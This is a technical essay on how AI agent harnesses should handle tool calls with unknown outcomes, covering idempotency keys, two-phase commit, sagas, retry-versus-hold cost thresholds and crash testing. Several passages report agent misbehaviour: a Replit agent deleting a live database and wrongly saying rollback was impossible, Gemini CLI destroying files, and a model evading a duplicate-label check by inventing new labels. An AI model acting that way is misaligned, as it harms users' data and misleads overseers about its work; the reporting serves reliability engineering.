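The condition on δ is stricter than the proof needs, because an out-of-date read-back can also omit a payment that has already happened. If the service's list of payments lags by two minutes, a payment that goes through in minute four won't be listed in minute five. Randomising the decision doesn't help much. By the same reasoning, a policy that completes the payment in 70% of cases where the original never ran will create a duplicate in at least 70% of cases where the original runs late enough.

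The theorem doesn't apply to a policy that is allowed to leave the payment incomplete. If the harness holds the payment instead of sending another request, it can't cause a duplicate, but the supplier remains unpaid if the first request never ran. A better model, or a person looking at the same payment list, has the same limit, because the theorem covers every policy that works from the same observations. Ruling out both a duplicate and a missed payment would require other evidence, such as confirmation from the payment company that it has cancelled the original request.

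Li identifies one condition under which checking works: a known upper limit, Δ, on how long a request can remain in progress. The harness waits Δ + λ after the timeout and then queries the service. By then, any payment from the original request has happened and is visible, so if none appears, the harness can safely pay again. This delays every write with an unknown outcome by Δ + λ, including the many whose original request ran immediately.

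The limit has to come from the service, and Li notes that few services document one. Guessing it is risky when some delays are very long. Li drew the delays from a log-uniform distribution between 40 seconds and two hours, so a delay of one to two hours was as likely as a delay of one to two minutes. That distribution implies that a check ten minutes after sending would come too early for about 48% of the late requests, and a check after an hour would come too early for about 13%.

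A limit on the first request also does not necessarily apply to the second. The recovery model in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats the two separately, because otherwise a system could conclude too early that all its requests had finished. If the second payment request also times out, the harness has to start waiting again.

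### Why repeating with the same key works

With an idempotency key, the harness doesn't need to find out what happened to the first request. Li's second proposition assumes a service that carries out the request for each key at most once and answers any repeat with the original result. If a fault interrupts a batch, the service must also resume the batch where it stopped when it receives the same key again. The harness can then repeat the request with the same key until it receives an acknowledgement, and the write takes effect exactly once.

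The original request, any late or redelivered copy and every repeat carry the same key, so at most one of them can take effect. The harness repeats the request until the service acknowledges it, so at least one does. The action therefore takes effect exactly once, whether the original request never ran, ran without a reply, ran late, ran partly or reached the service twice.

In the example of the payment that runs after twenty minutes, suppose the harness sends the request again after five minutes with the same key. The service pays the supplier and records the key. When the original request leaves its queue, the service finds that key in its records and doesn't pay again.

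This is consistent with the Two Generals problem. The key only makes it safe to retry the request. At five o'clock, the harness may still not know whether the service has paid, so the books may still be wrong. The proposition also doesn't guarantee completion by any particular time, because a service that stays down will never acknowledge the request.

The first request must carry the key. If the harness adds a key only after the timeout, or sends a different key with the second attempt, the service cannot match the repeat to the original and will treat it as a new payment.

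The service must also keep the key for long enough. Birrell and Nelson's servers could discard their record of an idle caller after about five minutes, which was long enough when the only repeats were automatic retransmissions a few moments later. The service must keep the key much longer if a person might release a held payment the next morning. Zhu and colleagues therefore hold that a key's expiry does not justify a retry.

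Other designs reduce the amount a server has to remember. Liskov, Shrira and Wroclawski developed a protocol that still relies on the receiver to detect duplicates, but the receiver can do so reliably even when it has stored nothing about the sender. The protocol uses loosely synchronised clocks. If the clocks drift too far apart, performance suffers, but the receiver still detects duplicates reliably.

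### Two-phase commit: wait or guess

Database designers faced a similar dilemma when they spread a single transaction across several computers. Lamport and Fischer explain in *Byzantine Generals and Transaction Commit Protocols* that many databases at some point irrevocably decide whether to commit a transaction, which makes its changes permanent, or abort it. In a distributed database, this decision must reach every affected site. If one bank's computer is to subtract 4,000 euros from the company's account and another bank's computer is to add it to the supplier's, either both changes must happen or neither.

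Two-phase commit, the standard solution, makes one computer the coordinator. In the first phase, the coordinator asks each participant whether it can make its change. A participant that votes yes saves the change to disk without making it final and locks the account so that no other transaction can alter the balance. In the second phase, the coordinator decides to commit if all the votes were yes and to abort otherwise. It records the decision and sends it to every participant.

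If a participant loses contact before it votes, it can safely abort, because the coordinator can't commit without its vote. After it votes yes, it can't safely commit or abort until it learns the decision. Suppose the company's bank has voted yes and then loses contact with the coordinator. If it commits when the decision was to abort, the company loses 4,000 euros that the supplier never receives. If it aborts when the decision was to commit, the supplier receives money that nobody has paid. The protocol therefore requires the bank to block, which means keeping the account locked until it learns the decision. Every other payment from that account has to wait.

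The participants can ask one another for the outcome. This works if one of them has received the decision or hasn't voted yet, but not if all the participants they can reach have voted yes and are still waiting for the decision.

In an interview with Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, Gray described what can happen if computers guess instead. Two machines lose the phone line between them, and each treats the other as down. Both continue to serve customers, both hand out the same ten dollars, and their databases no longer match. Gray's group developed a mathematical model showing that a reliable system needs at least three machines. Three machines can vote, so two that are still in contact can carry on while the third stops.

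Extra machines make blocking rarer, but they take time to coordinate. Lamport and Fischer proved that a protocol that tolerates k crashes needs at least k + 1 consecutive message delays in the worst case, even if computers fail only by ceasing to send messages. If message delays have no limit, no protocol can guarantee that the machines ever reach a decision, even when at most one may crash.

A blocked participant and a harness with a held payment have failed closed in much the same way, and both make others wait. But before voting, the participant prepared to either finish or undo the transaction, so it can do whichever is needed as soon as the coordinator returns. Most outside services don't offer an agent such a preparation step, because any customer whose software crashed at the wrong moment could leave the service's records locked. Card payments have a similar step, in which a merchant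 reserves an amount to collect later, but the reservation expires if the merchant never collects it.

### What "exactly-once" products deliver

Some products nevertheless advertise exactly-once processing, and within limits the description is fair. With Apache Kafka, a widely used system for passing messages between programs, a program can read a message, process it and write a result that counts only once, even if the program crashes and repeats the work. Kafka uses a single transaction to save both the result and the record of which messages the program has read, so after a crash either both are saved or neither is.

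Zhu and colleagues point to two research systems with strong exactly-once guarantees. RIFL keeps lasting records of requests and their completion inside cooperating storage systems, and Beldi uses controlled logging to make workflows of small cloud functions transactional. In both cases, the people who built the guarantee also controlled the storage where the action took effect.

The guarantee does not cover calls to services outside the system. If a Kafka program pays the supplier while processing a message and then crashes, it will process the message again and may pay the supplier twice. Temporal's exactly-once guarantee has the same limit.

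The harness can't close this gap with its own database. If it records the invoice as paid before it calls the payment service, a crash between the two steps leaves the supplier unpaid. If it calls the service first, a crash before the record is saved can lead to a second payment. A transaction can't combine the two steps, because the payment happens on another company's computers. Zhu and colleagues likewise argue that a caller can't prevent duplicates by keeping its own record if the provider doesn't store which requests it has carried out.

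### Who can supply the guarantee

*End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) gives the general reason. Some functions can be implemented completely and correctly only with the help of the applications at the two ends of a communication system. The network can provide a partial version, which may improve performance but doesn't replace the work at the ends.

"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" includes the example of ARPANET acknowledgements, which confirmed that a message had reached the destination computer. This was of little use to applications, which needed confirmation that the other computer had acted on the message. An agent has the same problem when a payment service replies "request accepted", because the reply doesn't show whether the payment was made.

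A network can discard packets that it has accidentally copied, but it cannot recognise a request that an application repeats on purpose after a failure, because the repeat looks like a new message. Only the application can recognise it as a duplicate. Similarly, a harness cannot tell whether a second payment call from the model is a retry or a payment of another invoice for the same amount.

Spector, citing an earlier version of Saltzer's argument, concluded that a communication system can only help achieve high reliability, and that the remote operation must also be specially built for it. When an agent makes a payment, the agent's side has to identify which requests belong to the same intended payment and give them the same key, because the service can't identify them itself. The service has to refuse to carry out more than one request with the same key, because only it can stop a request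 it has already received. The service's guarantees about repeats, read-backs, delays and reversals are its tool contract, and a developer who wants exactly-once payments should read it before choosing a model or a framework.

Even a good contract covers only the service's own part. The payment company may have to send the transfer on to a bank, and if the bank doesn't reply, the company, like the agent, can't tell whether the transfer went through. Similarly, a mail service can honour an idempotency key and accept a message only once, yet still deliver two copies. If the recipient's mail server accepts the message but its acknowledgement gets lost, the sending server sends it again.

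## Deciding which actions to hold and which to repeat

If a payment service accepts idempotency keys, the harness can repeat a timed-out request with the same key at almost no risk. If the service doesn't accept them, as many don't, the harness has to choose between repeating the request and holding it. The right choice depends on how much harm a duplicate payment or a delay would do.

### Comparing the two costs

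Let p be the probability that the first request took effect or still will. D is the loss from a duplicate, L is the loss from the delay if the first request never takes effect, and H is the cost of having a person find out what happened and act on it.

A repeat does damage only if the first request takes effect, so it costs pD on average. A hold always costs H. It also costs L if the first request never takes effect, which has a probability of 1 − p, so holding costs H + (1 − p)L on average. Repeating is therefore cheaper when

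pD < H + (1 − p)L,

which rearranges to

p < (H + L) / (D + L).

The threshold varies enormously between actions, as these invented but plausible amounts in euros show:

| Action | D | L | H | Repeat if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the supplier's invoice | 4,000 | 50 | 20 | 1.7% |
| Charge a customer's card, with refunds available | 25 | 50 | 20 | 93% |
| Page an on-call engineer | 1 | 5,000 | 20 | Any value (always repeat) |

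For the invoice, D is the full 4,000 euros, assuming the supplier never returns the money. If p is 50%, repeating the request costs 2,000 euros on average and holding it costs 45 euros, so the harness should repeat the request only if it is nearly certain that the first one failed.

For the card charge, D is the cost of a refund and an apology. With p at 50% as before, repeating the charge costs 12.50 euros and holding it still costs 45 euros. Holding is cheaper only if the first charge almost certainly went through.

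The page alerts the engineer responsible for a service that has gone down. A second alert is a brief annoyance, while a missing one could leave the service down for hours. The formula gives a threshold slightly above 100%, which no probability can exceed. This happens whenever D is smaller than H, because spending 20 euros of someone's time to prevent a one-euro loss makes no sense.

The threshold is sensitive to D. If the company expects nine out of ten suppliers to return a duplicate payment, and chasing the money costs 50 euros in work each time, D falls from 4,000 euros to 450 and the threshold rises from 1.7% to 14%. That is still too low to justify a blind repeat after most timeouts.

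Some actions have a high D and a high L. If a duplicate payroll run would cost 200,000 euros and a late one 20,000, the threshold is about 9%, so the harness should usually hold the run. But the run can't stay in a queue until Monday, and L is a guide to how quickly a person has to respond.

A check can change the decision by changing p. Suppose 100 payments time out, of which 40 have already gone through, 10 will go through later and 50 never will. Before any check, p is 50%. If the harness queries the service and finds no payment, it can rule out the 40 completed ones, assuming the service's records are current. Of the remaining 60, 10 will go through later, so p falls to about 17%. That is low enough to repeat the card charge but ten times too high for the invoice payment, which the harness can safely repeat only if it can also rule out a late payment.

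### When the numbers are missing or misleading

An operator rarely knows p, but can estimate it from how earlier timeouts at the same service ended. A low threshold requires a lot of evidence. To be 95% confident that p is below 1.7%, the operator would need about 170 earlier timeouts, with the action having taken effect in none of them, and a change to the service could make that record useless. A rough guess is enough for the card charge, and no estimate is needed for the page. The formula is useful mainly because many actions have a threshold close to zero or 100%.

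This calculation is less reliable during an outage, when one provider's failure can make thousands of outcomes unknown at once. Suppose 5,000 card charges time out within ten minutes. If the probability p that a charge went through is 50%, repeating them all costs 62,500 euros on average. But the timeouts probably share a cause, so the actual loss could be much higher or lower. It would be 125,000 euros if the provider processed every charge and lost only its replies, because every customer would pay twice, and zero if the provider processed none.

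The other costs change too. An angry customer probably costs more when thousands of others are angry on the same day. Reviewing 5,000 cases separately at 20 euros each would cost 100,000 euros and might take the staff days, but a single call to the provider might settle them all. The harness should therefore count unknown outcomes for each provider. Above a set limit, it should stop repeating payments and pass the whole group to a person as one incident.

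Some losses can't sensibly be given a value for D. A hospital agent that orders a second dose of a drug may harm a patient, and that harm can't be weighed against a pharmacist's time. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* treats the stakes of an action separately from its reversibility, and classes tasks that affect someone's health or safety as high-stakes. For these tasks, a fixed rule such as "no second order without a pharmacist's approval" is better than an invented value.

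The operator bears H, but much of D may fall on a customer. For example, a duplicate charge that costs the company 25 euros to refund could cause the customer's rent payment to fail. An operator who counts only the company's own costs will repeat actions too often.

### Why reversibility depends on the receiving system

D is low when a duplicate is easy to undo. *The Undo Button Your Agent Assumes Exists* (tianpan.co, 2026) argues that reversibility is a property of the system where an action lands, which would make labeling each tool "reversible" or "irreversible" an unreliable way to derive D. The same request to delete a customer record is easy to undo if the database only marks the record as deleted, but impossible to undo if the database erases it and nobody kept a copy.

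*Remediation*, a blog post about recovering from agents' mistakes, gives two examples. An agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a user's live database and said a rollback was impossible, but the user tried one and recovered the data. Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent, failed to create a folder and then moved the user's files as if the folder existed. Moving a file is usually one of the easiest actions to reverse, but here each move destroyed a file.

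*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets out three requirements for restoring a previous state exactly. Someone must have recorded that state in full. Whoever wants to restore it must already have the authority to do so without another person's help. No outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change. A second payment to the supplier meets only the first requirement. The company knows its previous balance, but it can't take the money back out of the supplier's account, and the supplier may already have spent it.

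The problem is older than agents. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) distinguished "protected" actions, which a database must be able to undo, from "real" ones, which nobody can undo, such as dispensing cash. Gray illustrated the difference with the Greek myth of Theseus, who could retrace his path out of the Labyrinth by following a string but could not undo killing the Minotaur.

Reversibility can also change over time, so an undo that is harmless a minute after an action may do damage the next day. Waghmare and Sufi tested ways to restore a text file after an agent had edited it. Restoring a saved copy brought back the original text exactly, but it also erased any edits a colleague had made in the meantime. A procedure that merged the versions kept both the restored text and the colleague's edit when that edit was in a separate paragraph, but it left overlapping edits unresolved.

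*Revisable by Design* (2026) assigns each action a reversibility class and calculates a "reversibility ratio" for a task. The tool configuration fixes this ratio before the task starts. Classifying actions in advance helps with planning because it shows which steps deserve attention, but it can't account for later events that make an action harder to undo, such as a customer reading an email or a colleague editing a file.

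Even people who study a tool closely may disagree about its class. Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools on 20 servers that connect agents to outside software, using five classes. Sufi then reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Of the 148 ratings from this review, only 75 matched the originals, and 67 were higher, meaning harder to reverse. The match rate doesn't measure accuracy, because the review wasn't independent. Some of the differences came from assumptions about whether outsiders would see the change and who could carry out the recovery. Both depend on where a company uses the tool.

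The operator therefore has to supply this information for each tool, and should update it when a backup schedule or a refund policy changes.

### What compensation repairs and what it leaves

When nobody can restore the previous state, a compensating action may still repair most of the damage. Database researchers developed this idea for long jobs, which would hold on to parts of the database and delay everyone else if run as one transaction. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting such a job into a sequence of smaller transactions, called a saga. The database guarantees that either every transaction completes or compensating transactions repair whatever the unfinished sequence did.

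Chang and Geng (2025) applied sagas to AI agents in *SagaLLM*. If an agent books a hotel and then a train but fails to book the flight, the system cancels the bookings in reverse order. Chang and Geng chose sagas partly to avoid the blocking that two-phase commit can cause. A saga doesn't lock anything between steps, since each booking takes effect as soon as the agent makes it.

The drawback is that other people see the intermediate steps. While the agent holds the hotel room, another guest may find the hotel full and go elsewhere, and cancelling the booking later doesn't bring that guest back. The hotel may also keep a cancellation fee. *Fault Tolerance and Data Consistency Using Distributed Sagas* explains that a compensating transaction undoes a step semantically but doesn't necessarily return the database to its original state. D for a compensable action is therefore the cost of the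 compensation plus any damage it doesn't undo.

These leftover effects help explain why writers disagree about which actions are irreversible. *Task-State Governance* (2026) counts a mistaken notification as compensable because the agent can send a cancellation message, while tianpan.co treats a sent message as irreversible because the recipient has seen it. When deciding whether to repeat or hold an action, the label matters less than the harm a repeat would do, which is small for a delivery notice whether it is called compensable or irreversible.

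Sagas also don't account for steps whose outcome is unknown. In Chang and Geng's formulation, if a step fails, the system compensates for all the steps before it. This works if the failed step had no effect. But if the flight booking succeeded and the request timed out because the reply was lost, the system cancels the train and the hotel and leaves the traveller with a flight. Cancelling the flight as well is safe only if the airline ignores cancellations for bookings that don't exist and the booking request can't arrive after the cancellation. Compensating for a payment without knowing whether it went through is worse, because the system may refund a charge that never happened.

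A compensation is also a write, so it can time out. If a refund request gets no answer, the harness then has to either repeat the refund or hold it. A system that relies on refunds to keep D low should send them with idempotency keys wherever the service accepts such keys.

### What duplicates cost Santander and Knight Capital

On Christmas Day 2021, the British arm of the bank Santander repeated about 75,000 payments, worth £130 million, that 2,000 of its business customers had made to employees and suppliers. Harty (2021) reports in *Santander accidentally sent people $175 million on Christmas Day* that a scheduling issue caused the error and that the money came from the bank's own reserves. An AI agent can cause the same kind of duplicate if it repeats a payment after a timeout without checking whether the first attempt went through, although neither an agent nor a timeout was involved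 here.

D for these payments was somewhere between the cost of the recovery work and the full £1,700, depending largely on what other people did. Many recipients had accounts at rival banks, so Santander had to ask those banks for help, and LBC's *Santander pays £130m to tens of thousands of people and businesses* (2021) noted that this could make recovery difficult. Six days after the error, a Santander spokesperson said the process was working effectively but declined to tell Harty how much the bank had recovered. An operator who sets a low D because "the supplier will send it back" is guessing what the supplier will do.

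Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost far more because its software kept repeating orders. According to the US markets regulator's legal order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013), Knight's router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent these to stock exchanges. The router was supposed to stop once it had bought or sold the requested number of shares.

In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on seven of its router's eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth. That server still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, engineers had moved the part of Power Peg that counted completed trades and had not retested the rest of the function. The new code reused a setting that had once activated Power Peg, so on the morning of 1 August, orders with that setting activated it again on the eighth server.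 Power Peg kept sending orders to the exchanges without counting completed trades. Another part of Knight's system detected that the customers' orders were complete, but this information never reached the router.

In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. It ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of others it hadn't meant to sell. A broker can reverse a mistaken trade by making the opposite one, but only at the current price, and Knight's own orders had helped to move prices. The company lost over $460 million on these positions, more than $2 million for each of the 212 orders.

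The formula above assumes a single repeat and so at most one duplicate. Knight's losses show what happens when nothing limits the number of repeats. The SEC found that Knight lacked adequate controls on the router's output, such as a comparison between the orders entering and leaving it, and had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally. An equivalent control for the invoice agent would stop further payments when the total value of the payment requests it has sent exceeds the total value of the invoices due. This limit works even if the operator has estimated p and D badly.

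### When stopping is the dangerous choice

Knight's staff made the problem worse when they tried to fix it with a rollback, which is normally the cautious response to a bad release. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had received it, and those servers then began to run the old function too.

Suppose an agent is moving a company's customer records to a new database and gets no answer to its request to switch all users over. Some users may now be saving changes to the old database and others to the new one. If the harness holds the migration, the two sets of records will differ more as users keep saving changes. If it rolls back, it may discard changes users have saved in the new database. Repeating the switch is safe if the request sets a value, such as "send all users to the new database", but repeating a step that copies records could create duplicates.

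The operator should resolve this before the migration starts. For each stage, they can decide whether an interrupted agent should finish or go back, and mark the stages where both databases work and waiting does no harm. The agent can then move to the nearest marked stage before it holds.

Alarms and emergency stops are simpler, because a missing one is much worse than a duplicate. Repeating a "stop" command has no effect on a machine that has already stopped, so the harness should keep sending it until a sensor or a person confirms that the machine has halted. Duplicate alarms can still add to an overload like that of the Washington metro's controllers, who received thousands of alarms each week. Repeated alarms should carry the same incident number, so that an engineer sees one incident with several alerts.

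These actions also need different treatment when the missing information is about permission. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) describes a control layer for robots directed by a language model. The operator signs a "mission" that lists the permitted actions, objects and places, and the layer checks every action the model proposes against it. In the paper's example, a hospital robot is permitted to carry a package of medicine to Nurse Station 101. If its camera picks up a sign redirecting deliveries to Station 103, the layer blocks the change because the operator didn't sign it.

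For ordinary actions, the layer fails closed. It rejects an action if the mission has expired, the robot's position data is out of date, or the checking software has an error. But a moving robot that can't get permission for anything, including braking, would be dangerous. Chepuri and Srivastava therefore suggest authorising a small set of emergency actions in advance, such as stopping, releasing dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position and asking a person for help. A separate policy allows each of these only under narrow conditions.

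The conditions matter because an attacker could use the emergency route to get around the ordinary checks, or fake emergencies to keep the robot from working. In an early test, the layer wrongly let a robot return to base because the mission didn't require the battery to be low. After the researchers added that condition, the layer rejected the same action. The main experiments tested whether the layer blocked unauthorised actions, and it did in all 109 cases where a model proposed one. The experiments didn't measure how well the emergency actions work, so those are still a design proposal.

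Even a short list has to suit the particular machine. A robot that releases force frees a trapped hand, but it also drops whatever it is holding. A software agent's list might include paging an engineer, pausing its own queue of payments and revoking its own access. It shouldn't include anything that moves money or deletes data, since an operator can almost always postpone those actions until a person responds.

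### Defaults for common actions

The defaults below apply when a write has timed out and the service doesn't accept idempotency keys. "Check first" means querying the service and repeating the write only if the result brings p below the threshold. Operators should adjust the defaults to the receiving system, and should stop repeating payments and customer messages during a provider outage.

| Action | Default | Reason |
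|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Repeat until confirmed | A second stop changes nothing, while a missing one can injure someone |
| Alarm or page to an engineer | Repeat until someone acknowledges it | A duplicate costs less than a review |
| Setting a value, such as marking an invoice as paid | Repeat, unless someone else may have changed it since | A second request has the same effect as one |
| Support ticket or calendar entry | Check first | Staff can delete a duplicate, but the check is cheaper |
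| Routine email to a customer | Check first | A second copy is a nuisance that nobody can recall |
| Small card charge | Check first | A refund repairs most of the damage |
| Stage of a migration | Check first, then finish or go back as planned | Waiting can do as much damage as a wrong repeat |
| Supplier payment or payroll run | Hold, with a deadline, unless the service can rule out a late payment | Recovery depends on the recipients |
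| Stock trade | Hold and alert a trader at once | The price may move before anyone can reverse a duplicate |
| Deletion by position, such as "delete the oldest backup" | Hold | A repeat would delete a different backup |
| Drug order or other action affecting someone's health | Hold and alert the responsible professional at once | Neither a duplicate nor a delay has a sensible price |

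## Building and crash-testing the layer that runs tool calls

To be able to recover from a crash, a harness has to save an intent record to disk before it sends a tool call. Databases have long used this technique, which is called write-ahead logging.

### Five steps for every write

1. Save the intent, including the invoice number and the exact request the harness is going to send.
2. Create one idempotency key and save it in the same record.
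3. Change the record's status to "sending", wait until the database confirms the change, and then send the request with the key.
4. Save the result as succeeded, failed or unknown.
5. After a restart, read the record before sending anything or letting the model continue.

The wait in step 3 is easy to leave out because everything works without it until something crashes. If the request goes out while the database is still saving, a crash can leave a payment with no record.

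In step 4, "failed" requires evidence that the payment did not happen and will not happen later, such as a rejection because the account number is invalid. A timeout is "unknown", and so is a server error that could have come after the payment.

Suppose the harness crashes while paying the 4,000-euro invoice, and the payment service accepts idempotency keys:

| When the harness crashes | Status in the record | What has happened | What to do after the restart |
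|---|---|---|---|
| Before saving the intent | No record | No payment | Start from step 1 |
| After saving the intent and the key | Planned | No payment | Check that the invoice is still due and approved, then send |
| After changing the status, before the request leaves | Sending | No payment | Repeat with the same key |
| While the request is on its way | Sending | No payment yet, but one may follow | Repeat with the same key |
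| After the service pays, before the reply arrives | Sending | The supplier has the money | Repeat with the same key |
| After the reply arrives, before saving it | Sending | The supplier has the money | Repeat with the same key |
| After saving "succeeded" | Succeeded | The supplier has the money | Give the model the saved result and send nothing |
| After saving "unknown" | Unknown | Either is possible | Repeat with the same key until it expires, then hold |

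The harness can't tell the four "sending" rows apart, but repeating the request with the same key is right in all of them. If the service doesn't accept keys, "sending" means the outcome is unknown, and the harness has to check or hold as it would after a timeout.

*Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) tested a harness built along these lines. The harness carried out three simulated operations (adding an alert, updating a ticket and moving a case to its next stage) while Xu injected ten kinds of fault. A separate database on the service's side counted the effects. In 200 trials where either the harness crashed just after an action or a request arrived twice, the full system produced no duplicates. Three simpler versions, without intent records or keys, each produced duplicates in 117 of the 200.

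Xu then switched off only the check with the service after a crash. There were still no duplicates, but in all 100 trials where the harness crashed after the action had taken effect, it could not determine what had happened. A key prevents the supplier from being paid twice, but someone still has to find out whether the payment went through.

These safeguards slow the harness down. On Linux, Xu's full system completed about 42 operations per second, compared with 319 without the safeguards. Some of the slowdown came from a tamper-proof log that an invoice agent may not need. On a slower Windows machine that saved to a USB drive, the median operation took about 91 milliseconds longer, which hardly matters when a model takes seconds to write each tool call.

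If the harness can't save the intent, it should not send the payment. That delays the payment, but at least everyone knows it hasn't happened.

### How Stripe handles keys

Services differ in what a key guarantees. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* describes the large payment company's rules, which differ between the two versions of its API. In API v1, once Stripe starts carrying out a request, it saves the response under the request's key. A repeat with the same key and parameters gets the same response and triggers no second payment. If the parameters differ, Stripe returns an error. If Stripe rejects a request before starting on it, for example because the parameters are invalid, it saves nothing, so the harness can correct the request and try again.

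The saved response can be an error. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* tells developers to treat a response with status 500, a general server error, as indeterminate, because the payment may have gone through. Repeating the request with the same key returns the same 500. If a harness treats this as proof of failure and retries with a new key, it may pay twice. The harness should instead save the outcome as unknown and look the payment up, or wait for a webhook, a message that Stripe sends when something changes in the account. Stripe recommends attaching a local identifier, such as the invoice number, to each request so that the harness can match a later webhook to its record.

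Stripe's API v2 handles this case better. When a request is repeated, Stripe doesn't redo work that succeeded. It tries to finish work that failed or stopped halfway, and returns an updated response.

If a request arrives while Stripe is still processing an earlier one with the same key, Stripe returns a conflict error. The harness should wait and retry with the same key, because a new key could start a second payment.

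Stripe's API v1 keeps keys for at least 24 hours and may then delete them, after which a repeated request counts as a new payment. Stripe therefore advises developers to stop retrying 24 hours after the original request. If the outcome is still unknown by then, they should find out what happened before sending the request again with either the old key or a new one. The window is 30 days in API v2 but only 30 minutes at Chargebee, a billing service. A payment held over a weekend outlasts the guaranteed window in Stripe's API v1 and at Chargebee, so the intent record should include the key's expiry time, counted from the first request.

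Stripe's client libraries can create idempotency keys and retry automatically, but only within one call to the library. For retries after a restart, Stripe tells developers to create and save the key themselves.

Where a service doesn't accept keys, a precondition can sometimes prevent duplicates instead. One of Xu's operations moved a case to its next stage only if the case was still in the expected stage. Even the versions without safeguards never repeated the move, because the service rejected the second request. A bookkeeping tool could similarly mark an invoice "paid" only if it is still "approved".

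### Why a hash of the request makes a poor key

AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP04 Implement idempotent task execution patterns*, part of Amazon's guidance for building agents, says key generation is the step where most teams go wrong. It warns against creating a new random key for each retry, which would defeat the purpose. It recommends computing the key as a hash (a short fingerprint) of the workflow's ID, the task type and the request body, so that the same operation always has the same key.

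Deriving the key from a hash of the request works for an ordinary program, which sends the same bytes when it retries. But a model may reword its request. Its first call may give the payment reference as "Invoice 2041" and its second as "Payment for invoice 2041". The hashes differ, so the service receives two different keys and pays twice.

*Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) studied how often agents cause harm when they redo interrupted work, using recorded runs from AppWorld, a set of simulated apps in which agents act by writing blocks of code. If a block fails at its third call, for instance, the first two may already have taken effect, and the agent usually rewrites the block and runs it again. Of 143 such recoveries, 30 left lasting harm, and two thirds of those involved duplicates. Ordinary errors in the agents' code were enough to cause this harm, without any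 lost replies. Most of the runs came from older models, and nearly all of the confirmed cases involved a shopping app, so the rate may not apply to current agents.

Trofimov and Novikov then worked out what would have happened if each call had carried a key made by hashing its content. Exact matching would have caught 96 of the 113 duplicated writes in the harmful recoveries. Most of the misses came from a task where the agent saved copies of one address under new names. But the same keys would also have matched 250 writes that the tasks required, such as putting a product back into a cart that the agent had emptied, and a service that honoured the keys would have ignored those writes.

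Asking the model to supply the key doesn't solve the problem either. In a small pilot with one open model, Trofimov and Novikov required a label for each operation and rejected any label that the model reused with different content. Three repeats hit this check, and the model got around it each time by inventing a new label. They also cite Rubicon, a study that found new keys for old operations in 29 of 66 recoveries.

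Other designs adjust what goes into the key:

- *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* adds a time period to the hash. This lets an agent make the same payment again next month, but a retry just after the period ends has a new key.
- *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) computes the key only from fields that the developer selects for each tool. For an invoice, these could be the supplier and the invoice number, without the free-text reference. An email has no obvious equivalent.
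- *ACRFence* (2026) has a second model compare a call made after a restore with the logged original. If the two mean the same thing, it returns the saved response. If they differ in substance, for example in the recipient, it blocks the call. This copes with rewording, but the comparison can be wrong.

Tying the key to the piece of work is more reliable. An invoice has a number before it reaches a model, so the harness can create the key when the invoice arrives and save the key with the intent "pay invoice 2041". Stripe suggests deriving a key from something like a shopping cart's ID. A random key works as well, as long as the harness creates it once and saves it.

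The tool has to be designed so that the harness can tell a retry from a new payment, which a general transfer tool doesn't allow. If the model can only call "pay invoice 2041", the harness finds the existing record and sends the saved request again. It should ignore the model's new wording, because Stripe would reject a request that reused the old key with a changed reference. If the model now requests a different amount, the harness should hold the call until someone confirms that the original payment did not happen and is not still in progress, and only then give the corrected payment a new key.

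Some tasks don't come with a number, as when an agent handling a complaint may decide on its own to issue a refund. The harness can create the intent at the first call and hold any other refund to that customer, however the model words it, until the first refund's outcome is known. This will occasionally delay a justified second refund.

### What a tool's hints promise

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a tool's provider attach hints about how the tool behaves. In the 25 November 2025 version of the specification, the idempotent hint means calling the tool again with the same arguments has no additional effect. The destructive hint means the tool may delete or overwrite something, and setting it to false means the tool only adds things. A tool without hints counts as destructive and not idempotent, which is the cautious assumption.

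Both are only hints. The specification doesn't guarantee their accuracy and warns against relying on hints from untrusted servers. Li also describes the idempotent hint as only advisory.

Even accurate hints omit much of the information a harness needs. The idempotent hint covers only repeated calls with the same arguments, not reworded ones, and it doesn't specify how long the protection lasts. The destructive hint is easy to misread as a warning about irreversible actions. Sending an email only adds something, so a mail tool can correctly be marked non-destructive even though nobody can recall the email. The operator should therefore keep a separate list of each tool's contract and use the hints only as a starting point for it.

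### What existing engines do after a crash

Many teams rely on a durable execution engine, such as Temporal, to keep the record. It saves a job's progress so that the job can recover after a crash, but it still has to deal with the step that was running when the crash happened.

AWS's *Idempotency and retries* documents such an engine for Lambda, Amazon's service for running code without managing servers. By default, the engine starts saving a record that a step has begun, but runs the step without waiting for confirmation that the record was saved. After an interruption, it runs the step again. If a developer chooses the at-most-once setting, the engine waits for the confirmation before running the step, and raises a StepInterrupted error after an interruption.

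That setting applies only to a single attempt. The step's retry policy receives the error and may start another attempt, so the step is limited to one attempt only if the policy allows no retries. This combination makes the step run at most once, not "exactly once" as stated in a warning box on the same page. If the crash comes after the note but before the payment, the supplier gets nothing and the engine doesn't try again. Code that catches StepInterrupted should save the outcome as unknown.

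For services that accept keys, AWS recommends creating a random key in its own step. The engine saves the result of that step, so every attempt at the payment uses the same key. For an agent, a saved key is better than the hash because rewording the request doesn't change it.

Temporal likewise repeats an interrupted step unless a developer limits it to one attempt. A reply in the company's forum thread *Execution Guarantees of Activities* suggests heartbeats, which are progress notes that a running step sends to the server and the next attempt can read. Sending a heartbeat right after a payment helps, but the process can still crash after the payment and before the heartbeat. Temporal notes that a step that isn't safe to repeat causes no error on the platform, even if it damages the application.

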